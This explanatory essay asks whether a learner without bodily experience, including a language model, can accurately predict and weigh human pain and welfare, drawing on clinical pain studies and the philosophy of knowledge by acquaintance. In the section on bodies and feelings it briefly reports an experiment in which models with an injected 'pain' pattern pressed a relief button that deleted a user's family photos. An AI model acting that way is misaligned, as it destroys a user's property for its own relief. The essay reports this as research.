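# Can a learner without bodily experience build accurate models of human suffering and welfare?

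## What the question asks, and what would count as an accurate model

The question is whether a learner who has never felt pain, grief or contentment could still predict those feelings in other people, and give them the right weight, well enough to act on those people's behalf. It applies to humans who lack a particular experience, such as people born unable to feel pain. It also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn about feeling mostly from what people write.

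*Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* (Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes Mrs. L, an 84-year-old with moderate dementia who began to resist bathing, yell when staff moved her, and pace. Staff attributed this to her dementia. Her daughter's observations, a physical examination and her medical history pointed to osteoarthritis as a possible cause, and she grew calmer after monitored pain treatment. A program modeling her welfare might have to judge from her notes how much pain relief she would want if she could say.

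Saravanan and colleagues propose that a language model collect information from the daughter, the staff and the chart, show where these sources disagree, and leave the decision to a clinician. But people often make that decision poorly. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026) cites an estimate that over half of patients on mechanical ventilators have moderate to severe pain that goes unrelieved.

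### Four tasks

"Understanding" Mrs. L's suffering could mean knowing what it is like for her when two aides lift her out of bed. Philosophers call this phenomenal knowledge, and many of them think it requires acquaintance, the direct awareness of an experience that comes from having it. Understanding could also mean affect prediction, which here is predicting how strong her pain is, when it comes and what would ease it. Someone might predict her pain perfectly and still lack empathic concern, which is being moved by her distress and wanting to relieve it. Somebody also has to weigh the pain, deciding whether an hour of relief is worth an afternoon of drowsiness and whether her pain should come before that of the man in the next room. The second decision calls for an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's suffering is greater than another's.

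A skilled torturer predicts pain well and has no wish to relieve it, which shows that accurate prediction does not require concern. Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, identifying what someone feels, from affective empathy, responding with a feeling of one's own. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) notes that people can have either without the other. Neither is quite empathic concern, so *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) adds "compassionate" empathy, which includes being moved to help.

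*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that large language models beat human participants, including psychology students, on standard tests of cognitive empathy but scored well below them on affective empathy. The cognitive result is easier to interpret, because tests of affective empathy use questions about whether the respondent shares other people's feelings, and it is unclear what a language model's answers to those questions measure.

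Predicting suffering is also distinct from deciding how much weight to give it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 50 clinician-written pain cases to 14 models, many of them small or cheap. When the patient was a White man, the models' average severity ratings all fell between 7.5 and 8.3 out of 10, but the share of responses that chose the higher of two opioid doses ranged from 6% for one model to 93% for another. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the models were served and prompted. Even so, models that roughly agree about how much something hurts can disagree almost completely about what the pain justifies, and a test of severity ratings alone would miss that disagreement.

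### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a large set of numbers with no useful content. Training software gives it a stretch of text, has it estimate the next word or piece of a word, compares the estimate with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Much of the text is people's writing about things they had felt, such as a forum post from the third night of a kidney stone or a widower's letter. To predict well what follows "the epidural wore off and", the model has to learn regularities in what labour pain does to people, or at least in what they write about it.

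Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses. Training data is no longer only text, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes images, audio and video.

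Testimony here means what people say or write about their own experience, including the numbers they circle on a questionnaire. Most of a language model's evidence about pain is testimony or something further removed from the experience. Synthetic text is second-hand testimony. A rater's choice between two answers records which one the rater preferred, which may have little to do with whether it described a sufferer's feelings accurately. Video adds winces and groans, which aren't testimony but are still outward signs, the same ones Mrs. L's aides could observe. The model's estimate is never corrected against the feeling itself.

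Training a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) determines which outputs score well, but not what the model has to represent internally to produce them. Only experiments can find that out, so the training goal alone doesn't establish that the model has learned nothing but word patterns. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* moves toward that conclusion when it argues that language models' output is not independent judgement because they predict the next token. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large role in its training.

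### No body, and no feelings

"Without bodily experience" can mean without a body or without feelings. A program can have a body of sorts and feel nothing. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about space and physical action, on top of its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. A robot that uses it could carry pressure sensors that register damage to its gripper, but that damage would be no reason to think the robot feels pain. In animals, the corresponding process is nociception, the nervous system's handling of harmful stimuli. *Beyond the Ladder*, a set of tools for treating acute pain, distinguishes nociception from pain, which is a subjective experience.

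People can also suffer without physical injury. The same work counts social and existential distress as suffering, and grief has no particular site in the body. So a mind without a body, if one could exist, might still know something about loss from its own experience.

People disagree about whether any existing language model has feelings. The philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the idea of conscious chatbots, according to *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) holds that the evidence no longer allows anyone to dismiss the possibility. Anthropic considers it possible that its own model is conscious, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026).

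Experiments have not closed the gap. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model processes text about pain. Researchers injected that pattern artificially and offered the models a "relief" button that had a harmful side effect, such as deleting a user's family photos. According to Batat's *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?* (2026), models without the injected pattern pressed the button at most 4% of the time, and models with it up to 70.8%. Batat is unconvinced that this shows pain because the pattern is a concept the models absorbed from human writing, and training can produce a convincing performance of pain. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) complicates both the case for pain and Batat's objection. An injected pain state can change what a model does, and researchers can train the model to name the state without error. But simply asking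 about it yields almost nothing beyond what matched controls produce, with a largest excess of 2.2 percentage points. Even a fluent report would not settle much. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 often remarks that it may describe its situation positively only because training made it do so.

We can assess affect predictions without settling whether models feel anything. A prediction about Mrs. L's pain is right or wrong depending on how bad her pain is, whatever goes on inside the program. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) makes the same separation for companion chatbots, whose output can be studied independently of what they feel. The dispute does matter for phenomenal knowledge, which comes from having the experience. If models feel nothing, they have no such knowledge, and if they do feel something, it may not resemble the pain of arthritis.

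### What a model of welfare has to get right

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person overall, counting both the good and bad parts of their life, so pain is only part of it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the now-standard division of welfare theories into three kinds to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each kind requires a predictor to model something different.

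Hedonism holds that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a hedonist model of welfare has to get feelings right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that on Jeremy Bentham's simple version, this mainly means getting their intensity and duration right. John Stuart Mill wanted quality counted too, and held that the competent judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Accepting Mill's view partly answers the question, because a learner who has experienced neither pleasure would not be a competent judge of their quality.

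Desire theories hold that what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. The learner must then predict what Mrs. L wants, or wanted, which may be to stay alert for her daughter's visits even if that means some pain. This is closer to what a language model learns from, since people state their wishes in words, although Mrs. L no longer reliably does.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or achievement, are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. To predict welfare on this view, a model would need the right list and the facts of the person's life. Feelings could be one item among several, so a model that doesn't know what pain is like might still be right about much of a person's welfare. It might also get the total nearly right while getting the pain wrong, and that error would matter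 to someone like Mrs. L.

### Reports, feelings and scores

Researchers can't observe feelings directly, so they compare predictions about them with what people report. Empathic accuracy, the usual measure for human judges, is how closely a judge's estimate matches what the person says they felt. Clinicians treat self-report as the gold standard for pain, though it has known weaknesses. *An Objective Pain Score for Chronic Pain Clinic Patients* points out that a 0-to-10 rating reduces a subjective feeling to one number that is valid at the moment of asking, and so leaves out how chronic pain affects a patient's day. Reports are also hard to compare between people, because one patient may rate as a 7 what another would rate as a 5.

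*Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable* (Waydhas, Ull and colleagues, 2024) examines how well an observer can judge pain without the patient's report. The 75 intensive-care patients were awake, on ventilators, and unable to communicate adequately by speech, gesture or writing board. An experienced physician scored each one at rest on the Behavioral Pain Scale, which uses the face, the arms and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. The patients then rated their own pain by looking at numbers on an eye-tracking screen. The physician's scores had no detectable relation to the patients' ratings. Those ratings agreed with the patients' answers to a second pain question, which is good evidence that they answered consistently but weaker evidence that the ratings matched what they felt, because a person can make the same error twice.

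Some tests compare a tool's ratings with an observer's rather than with the patient's own report. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (2025) checks PainChek, which combines automatic face ratings with a checklist of other observed signs, against the Abbey Pain Scale, which an observer also fills in. If the Abbey scale misses what the eye-tracked patients were reporting, a tool that agrees well with it would miss it too. The opposite problem arises when a model is given the patient's own rating. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the written case included that rating, and two of four small models repeated it every time, so they would have scored as perfectly accurate.

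Comparisons of predictions with reports rely mainly on three numbers. The table uses invented ratings from six patients and two invented judges, Ruiz and Holm.

| | Patient's own rating | Ruiz | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Emil | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Faye | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation with own ratings | | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
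| Spread (standard deviation) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Correlation, written *r*, measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no such relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). With *x* for the patients' ratings, *y* for the judge's, and a bar for an average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Ruiz's correlation is 32 / √(60 × 17.5), or 0.99, and Ruiz puts all six patients in the right order. But correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of the judge's scores, so Ruiz could add 3 to every score and still get 0.99.

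Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Both judges are off by a total of 7 points over six patients, so they tie. This measure has its own weakness. If nearly everyone in a ward were at about 5, a judge could get a small error by writing 5 for everybody, without knowing anything about the individual patients.

Spread is how much a set of ratings varies from person to person, measured here by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Ruiz's ratings have about half the spread of the patients' own. This is called compression, and it harms the patients in the most pain. If the ward gives a strong painkiller to everyone rated 8 or above, nobody would get it under Ruiz's ratings, even though Emil and Faye rate their pain at 8 and 10. Holm's ratings put the patients with milder pain in the wrong order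 and have a lower correlation with the patients' own, but under them Emil and Faye would be the two patients who get the painkiller.

Something like the Ruiz example occurs in real wards. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* reports that nurses underestimate patients' pain, especially when the patient's own score is 4 or more. In the eye-tracking study, the physician's scores averaged 3.25 (standard deviation 0.70) on a scale from 3 (no pain) to 12 (worst pain). The patients' own scores averaged 3.95 (standard deviation 2.29) on a scale from 0 to 10.

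## What someone who has never felt pain does not know

The intensive-care physician whose scores had no detectable relation to the patients' own ratings had presumably felt pain at some time, so on that ward, having felt pain was not enough to judge it in someone else. Philosophers have given more thought to whether it is necessary. They have mostly imagined a person who has never felt pain but can read any book she wants, and asked what she still would not know.

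### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell distinguished two kinds of knowledge in a 1911 essay and a 1912 book chapter, both called *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*. A person is acquainted with something when she is directly aware of it, without inferring it or relying on any truth about it. Someone looking at a brown table is acquainted with the shade she sees. Learning that it is darker than the floor doesn't make her know the colour itself any better. She knows the table only by description, as whatever object is causing her sensations of sight and touch. Russell thought people are also acquainted with their feelings, so a person knows her own pain this way while it lasts, and afterwards through memory.

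Nobody is acquainted with another person's pain. Russell held that we know other minds only through what we perceive of their bodies, so Mrs. L's physician, her daughter and a program reading her notes all know her pain by description. If the program feels nothing, the physician differs from it in having felt pain himself, so he can think of hers as something like his own. Russell wrote that if we were not acquainted with our own minds, we could not imagine anyone else's.

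Russell also thought that description lets us know about things far beyond our own experience, but that every proposition we understand must be made up entirely of things we are acquainted with. A woman born unable to feel pain can meet this condition, because she has felt pressure, fear and dislike, and can think of pain as the sensation that makes people snatch a hand off a stove. A system acquainted with nothing could not meet it, and on Russell's principle would understand no sentences. Many later philosophers reject the principle because people seem able to use a concept by relying on others who understand it better, as a blind person does with "red".

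Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, calls any knowledge of a thing "objectual" and keeps "acquaintance" for the kind that involves direct awareness. Acquaintance in this sense is different from both skill and ordinary familiarity. An anaesthetist who has never needed an injection to numb a nerve can still know how to give one. After thirty years on a burns ward, a nurse could know burns as well as anyone in the hospital without ever having been burned.

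### Mary, who knows everything physical

In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by sonar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, a zoologist could learn everything about how that works and still not know what it is like to perceive an object that way. In 1982 Frank Jackson turned this idea into an explicit argument against physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are.

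Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, restates it. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything that follows about what causes what, including the role each brain state plays. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

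1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since leaving the room teaches her something new about them.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Jackson supports by asking how Mary would react to seeing the tomato. He thinks she would realise that other people's experiences had always had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her. She would not be indifferent, or say that she could have worked this out beforehand with a little more logic. The problem for physicalism is that she had been missing something about other people. Her own new experience is no threat to it, because before her release there were no facts about her experience of red for her to miss.

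Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* applies the case to pain. Suppose Mary has never felt pain, either because she has perfect health and a very safe room or because she has congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition that leaves people unable to feel any bodily pain. She knows the whole physiology of pain. If she has the condition, she works out a cure and applies it to herself. Then she burns her hand. The same premises apply. Before the burn she knew everything physical about other people's pain, and the burn seems to teach her something more about it, so the physiology left something out.

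The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument proves too much, because Mary would still learn something on her release even if a believer in non-physical minds had lectured her about experience over the black-and-white television. Jackson agreed that such lectures would not tell her everything. They could still tell her, for instance, that the experiences we call "yellow" and "blue" differ nearly as much as those of black and white. Similarly, a pain scientist could learn from patients that a burn feels more like a scald than like a cramp. Someone who has had none of these experiences can learn a good deal from descriptions about how they resemble and differ from one another.

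### What the burn gives her

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities and no information. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lewis accepted that no lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach someone what it tastes like, because he thought that knowing the taste consists of being able to recognise it when it comes again, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) adds being able to remember it. For Nemirow, being able to imagine an experience is enough to know what it is like.

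Lewis compared people to a device with two parts. One part stores the information it is given, reasons with it and answers questions. The other recognises patterns by making a template of each pattern it meets and matching later ones against it. The device may be unable to make a template from a stored description. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, or has the information in a form it cannot use, but it is not missing any facts. On this view, Mary's burn gives her a template for pain.

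Jackson did not think abilities could be all Mary gains. In his example, she has heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience, then remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so she must be wavering about something else, which Jackson took to be a fact about other people. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues instead that a person needs the phenomenal knowledge first in order to acquire the abilities, so that knowledge cannot consist of them.

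Earl Conee held that Mary gains acquaintance but no new fact, and Michael Tye has defended a version of the same idea. For Conee, to know what an experience is like is to have it and notice it. He imagined a Mary with no visual imagination and argued that she surely knows what seeing red is like while she looks at the tomato, even though she will never be able to call it up again. Similarly, Mrs. L may know exactly what her hip feels like while two aides are lifting her, but an hour later have no memory that would let her recognise or imagine the feeling. Cath suggests that acquaintance could explain what someone knows during an experience, and abilities what they know afterwards.

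Cath doubts that acquaintance fully explains what Mary gains, though. Mary might say, "I always wondered what it is like to see red, and now I know." People wonder about questions, so she now has an answer, and an answer is a truth of some kind. Conee responded that Mary could already refer to the experience by pointing at someone else who was having it and thinking "that is what it is like". Cath, following Tye, finds this a very different state of knowledge from thinking the same words about one's own experience. A dentist, for example, can point at a patient's toothache in this sense without feeling the pain.

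Brian Loar and other physicalists grant that Mary learns a truth, but say it concerns a fact she already knew under another concept. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. He already knew that someone was making a mess. The thought "I am making a mess" is new to him and changes what he does, but it is about the same mess. Similarly, Mary already knew her patients' pain as a pattern of nerve activity, and after the burn she can also think of that activity as "this".

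Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He argued that we find it obvious she would because we picture someone who knows a great deal and forget that she is supposed to know everything. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana. She catches them at once because she knows in detail how a nervous system reacts to blue things and observes those reactions in her own. A pain scientist with that much knowledge might likewise identify her first wasp sting without being told what it was. Jackson's supporters can answer that she identifies it only after she has been stung.

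Illusionists deny that there is any phenomenal consciousness for Mary to miss. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues for this by imagining a chamber that can put its occupant into an agonising state while making that state seem pleasant to her, or the reverse. Almost anyone choosing a setting would care only about how the state seemed. Shabasson concludes that the supposed feeling behind the seeming makes no difference. Even if he is right, someone looking after Mrs. L would still have to find out how bad things seem to her.

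Jackson later gave the argument up. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he explains that our knowledge of what pain is like has purely physical causes, including the memory trace that sustains it once the pain has gone. He argues that an opinion should not go beyond what the best account of its causes requires, so we have no grounds for concluding from our own feelings that they involve something non-physical. He attributed the persistent feeling that Mary discovers a new fact to the speed of sensation. Finding out what role a state plays normally takes a lot of collecting and comparing, as finding out that a drug slows a disease does. Sensation delivers that kind of information all at once, so it seems to be information about something else. By 2003, in a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), he thought that knowing what a state is like was presumably the ability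 to recognise, remember and imagine it, which is very close to Lewis's view.

One remark in Jackson's postscript matters whichever reply is right. He says it was always a mistake to hold that nobody could know what pain is like without having felt it, since a false memory trace would do just as well. Lewis allowed the same for "counterfeit traces" of a taste. Knowing what pain is like therefore requires the right sort of internal state, which people usually reach through experience. Neither philosopher gives a reason to think reading could produce this state, and both thought lessons could not.

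### What Mary can predict

None of these philosophers disputes Mary's ability to predict. Jackson stipulates that she knows every physical fact and everything that follows from those facts about causes. In his 1982 paper, she discovers how light from the sky acts on the retina and, through the nervous system, makes the vocal cords contract and the lungs expel air, so that the person says the sky is blue. The pain scientist therefore knows when a patient will say "eight" and when the patient will reach for the call button. If she had rated the patients' pain alongside Ruiz and Holm, her ratings would have matched the patients' own with a correlation of 1 and an error of 0. If some events in the brain are truly random, she would know only their probabilities, and her ratings could differ from the patients'.

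The Mary argument cannot show that predicting feelings requires having had them, because it assumes that Mary predicts perfectly without the experience. The argument is about what else she lacks, so it is a mistake to cite it as proof that a language model cannot predict suffering.

Some people think that feelings are non-physical but still affect the brain. If they are right, a complete physics would leave out some of the causes of a scream, and Mary's predictions would have gaps. Jackson avoided this problem in 1982 by holding that the non-physical side of experience has no physical effects, and in a later postscript he flatly denied that non-physical feelings act on the brain. But even if they do, Mary could learn their regular effects on behaviour without having the feelings herself, for example by counting how often people with a given injury scream.

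Jackson's stipulation that Mary has complete knowledge doesn't help the other side either, because it doesn't show how much anyone could learn from a real library. L. A. Paul, who writes about experiences that change the person who has them, prefers an "ordinary Mary" who knows about as much science as an actual scientist. An ordinary Mary has to guess, and people who have been hurt may well guess better.

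Lewis's list of abilities suggests that experience is most useful where there are few records. He wrote that someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Very few people have eaten Vegemite ice cream, so someone who has never tasted Vegemite will find few reports of it. They would have to infer an answer from the many reports about Vegemite and other salty ice creams, whereas the taster can simply imagine eating it.

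As Lewis words it, that ability is limited to predicting one's own behaviour. To predict someone else's, the taster must assume that the other person's palate is like his, and a person who grew up eating Vegemite may disagree with him about the ice cream. Recognition helps even less, because the burn teaches Mary to recognise pain only in herself. To recognise it in a patient, she has to read a face, a voice or a chart, all of which were available to her in the room. Imagination is therefore the ability on the list that could help an ordinary Mary understand other people's pain, and how much it helps is an empirical question.

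### Knowing why people avoid pain

Mørch's argument is a stronger challenge to the idea that prediction doesn't require experience. Mørch says that after the burn, Mary would think she now understands not only what pain is like but also why people try to avoid it. The philosopher Guy Kahane had argued that a first pain teaches why pain is bad, whereas Mørch's claim is about what people in fact do.

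Part of what this person does not know is why the feeling of pain makes people avoid it. We can explain the laws of chemistry by the laws of physics, but we have no further explanation for why the basic laws of physics hold. Pain seems to be different. People avoid it because of how it feels, and someone who is feeling it has no need to ask why that feeling makes people avoid it. Mørch finds it almost inconceivable that agony could make anyone try to get more of it simply because of how it feels, with no other motive. Someone who had never felt pain or pleasure could conceive of this as easily as a different law of gravity.

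The other part is about prediction. Mørch imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and, unlike Mary, has never heard that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once that she will try to avoid this feeling in future, and that anyone else who has it will too, unless they have a further reason not to. She doesn't need to observe repeated cases in herself or others, or even see herself pull away. In another version, Maya is so curious about pain that she grips a live wire until the current stops, but she can still tell that she would have let go if she hadn't been curious.

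Mørch concludes that feelings have causal powers that no physical description captures. Lewis could answer that evolution might have given us an expectation about pain, just as it seems to have given infants the expectation that objects do not act on each other at a distance. Mørch replies that this would explain the prediction but not the understanding. We can conceive of action at a distance if we try, but not of pain attracting people by its feel alone. Mørch similarly replies to Loar that a new concept for an old fact should not make the fact explain more than it did before.

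If Mørch is right about all of this, Maya can predict from a single experience that people try to avoid pain. But that is among the best-documented regularities, and anyone who has read a few novels knows it. Mary knew it before she was burned. Experience lets Maya make the prediction without collecting observations, which is little help to a learner who already has millions of them.

The regularity is also very coarse. Mrs. L's physician already knows that she would rather not hurt. The physician also needs to know whether she would accept an afternoon of drowsiness in exchange for an hour's relief, and cannot learn that from having stepped on a nail.

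Maya's prediction also applies only to people who have this feeling, and having it herself doesn't tell her who else does. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare disorder, report pain that does not bother them and that they have no inclination to avoid. Nikola Grahek, whose account Mørch accepts, concluded that normal pain has two components, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. Mørch accordingly restricts the argument to pain that includes the unpleasantness. If such a patient told Maya that his hand was in pain, her experience with her nail would lead her to expect, wrongly, that he would pull it away. Someone who had never felt pain but had read Grahek would correctly expect him not to.

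Even if Mørch's argument is right, people who have felt pain may have one advantage. Someone who knows why a pattern holds can often tell where it will fail, while a learner with only a record of past cases may not notice when a new case differs in an important way. It is an empirical question whether having felt pain helps people predict such exceptions in other people's pain.

### Telling someone what it is like

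People often try to convey what their experiences are like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for politicians and would-be recruits who had never been in one. If Paul is right that stories and testimony cannot teach what a new kind of experience is like, Marlantes's book could not have taught those readers what war is like. Faulkner's *Communicating your point of view* describes the same pessimism about childbirth, where arguably nobody learns what giving birth is like from reading a birth story.

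In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath traces the conflict to two plausible conditions. One is that a person knows what something is like only if she has experienced it, and the other is that she knows this only if she knows an answer to the question "What is it like?" Testimony can give her an answer, as when a friend tells us what time a play starts, but not the experience. Cath resolves the conflict by sorting this knowledge into three grades. Gold knowledge draws on one's own experience of the thing. Silver knowledge draws on one's own experience of something relevantly similar, as when an ambulance officer who has seen terrible injuries reads Marlantes and thinks combat must feel partly like that experience. Bronze knowledge consists of truths about how the thing feels, known without drawing on either kind of experience.

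Testimony can transmit bronze knowledge, but it can only guide a reader towards silver knowledge, by pointing out which of her own experiences to use and how to alter them in imagination. Cath notes that some experiences, perhaps including seeing red, may be so simple that they share no parts with any others, in which case nothing else a person has felt would help her imagine them.

Grahek's division of pain into two components suggests that someone who has never felt pain may still be able to imagine part of it. The sting of a burn may be as simple an experience as seeing red, and a woman born without pain may have no way to imagine it. But Grahek also describes people who felt a pure unpleasantness that they could not specify any further, so unpleasantness seems able to occur without the sting. If the woman has been seasick or has lost a parent, she has probably felt something of this unpleasantness,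 which is the component that makes pain matter to people. She could then have silver knowledge of that part of a stranger's pain and bronze knowledge of the rest, while a program that feels nothing could have only bronze knowledge of both.

The grades are not a strict ranking. Cath compares someone who has often looked around a room but has no mental imagery with someone who has seen only a photograph of it but has excellent imagery. The second may be better at imagining what it is like to look around that room. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that phenomenal knowledge generally ranges from exact to approximate. In an example that Cath takes from Lee, a woman raised in a black-and-white room sees a hundred labelled shades of red for five minutes a day, then has to identify the experiences without the labels. She does badly on the first day but improves with practice. Similarly, someone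 who has had one migraine presumably knows what migraines are like less exactly than someone who has had two hundred.

Bronze knowledge also comes in degrees, depending on how many true answers a person has and how complete they are. A student of war who has read only about the terror of combat knows less of what it is like than one who has also read about the elation. By this measure, a reader can know more than someone who was there. A woman who has passed one kidney stone knows what hers was like in a way that no reader does. But someone who has read ten thousand accounts knows that the pain often comes in waves, that many people vomit, and that some mothers find it worse than childbirth. That reader can probably predict better how the next patient's night will go.

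## How much one's own experience helps in predicting another's

A woman who has passed one kidney stone can guess that another patient's night will be much like hers. Someone who has only read accounts, even ten thousand of them, has to rely on what usually happens to other people. Anthropologists disagree about how much shared experience adds to understanding. *A Sorrow Shared is a Sorrow Halved* recounts that Renato Rosaldo grasped the grief and rage of the people he studied only after his own wife died in an accident. Unni Wikan argues that shared experience isn't necessary, and that regularly taking part in the other person's world matters more.

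### Simulation and theory

Simulation is one of philosophers' two main accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed it in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it in the most detail for feelings. On Goldman's version, a person imagines someone else's situation, responds to it emotionally, notices the response and attributes it to the other person. She doesn't have to know how her emotions work, just as an engineer can test a model plane in a wind tunnel without being able to calculate how it will behave. But she does have to set aside the ways she differs from the other person. If she hates hospitals and a patient doesn't, her hatred can distort her judgment of how the patient feels.

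Gordon thought that someone judging how a patient feels need not consult her own feelings at all, because she imagines being the patient rather than imagining herself in the patient's situation. Heal defended simulation mainly for reasoning. We predict what someone will conclude from some evidence by thinking about the same evidence ourselves. Her version helps little with predicting pain, because people don't come to feel pain by reasoning.

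On the rival account, which philosophers call theory-theory, people apply generalisations, for example that grief is usually sharpest early on and returns at anniversaries. They learn these by watching and listening to others, though some may be inborn.

Goldman's favourite example came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's left on time, but Tees's was delayed and took off five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says Tees is more upset. Goldman doubted they had all learned a rule about missed planes, and thought they imagined being each man. A theory-theorist can answer that "near misses hurt more" is an easy rule to pick up from other people's complaints.

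Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols raised a problem for the view that people predict others by simulating them with their own mental processes. If they did, their predictions should reproduce the quirks of those processes, yet people fail to predict some of them. For instance, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tend to take the pair on the right, which hardly anyone expects. Defenders of simulation reply that such predictions fail because the simulation has the wrong inputs, since someone reading about a row of stockings is not in the same state as a shopper looking at one.

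The accounts disagree about how well someone can judge an experience she has never had. If theory-theory is right, she lacks one observation, and enough testimony can make up for it. If simulation is right, her accuracy depends on what related experience she has. Someone who has never broken a leg has a working pain system and has felt other pains, so she can run a rougher simulation, but a person born unable to feel pain could not run one. The Perception-Action Model, a theory of empathy, is stricter. According to *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020), it implies that observers without similar experiences lack the mental representations needed to make sense of the other person's state. A language model that feels nothing could not simulate in Goldman's sense and would depend entirely on generalisations from text.

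People probably use both methods. Zaki (2016) cites evidence that children share other people's feelings before they can reason about them.

### What one case is worth

Whichever method the judge uses, we can work out how much her own case ought to count, at least in a simple example. Suppose people who break a wrist rate the worst of the pain from 0 to 10, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 4. Let J be the judge's rating of her own broken wrist, T the rating of the person she is judging, and r the correlation between J and T over many such pairs. If she just uses her own rating as her estimate, her expected squared error is

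E(J − T)² = 4 + 4 − 2 × 4r = 8(1 − r)

Now take a reader who has never broken anything and averages the reports of n people who have no connection with the target. That average varies around the true mean with variance 4/n, and the target's rating varies around it with variance 4. The expected squared error is

4 + 4/n = 4(1 + 1/n)

This is 8 with one report, 4.4 with ten, and barely above 4 with ten thousand. It never drops below 4, because an average contains no information about how this patient differs from others.

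If a judge knows the average and has also broken her wrist, her best estimate starts at the average and moves a fraction r of the way towards her own rating. If the average is 5, her own rating is 9, and r is 0.25, she should guess 6. The expected squared error of this estimate is 4(1 − r²).

| r | Own rating, undiscounted | Known average | Known average, corrected by own case |
|---|---|---|---|
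| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.76 |

At r = 0, the judge's own case is exactly as informative as one stranger's report. Krueger (1994) makes a similar point with a woman who enjoys Bergman films. If she treats her own taste as one chip drawn from an urn of unknown contents, she may reasonably think the films more popular than her fiancé does. As r rises, the judge's own case becomes more informative. Setting the first two formulas equal gives n = 1/(1 − 2r), the number of strangers whose ratings would predict as well as the judge's own. That number is two at r = 0.25 and five at r = 0.4. Once r passes 0.5, the judge's own rating predicts better than those of any number of strangers, even if the judge doesn't discount it.

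If she does discount her own case, using it can't make her predictions worse, but it may improve them very little. It reduces the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from 2 points to 1.94 at r = 0.25, and to 1.73 at r = 0.5.

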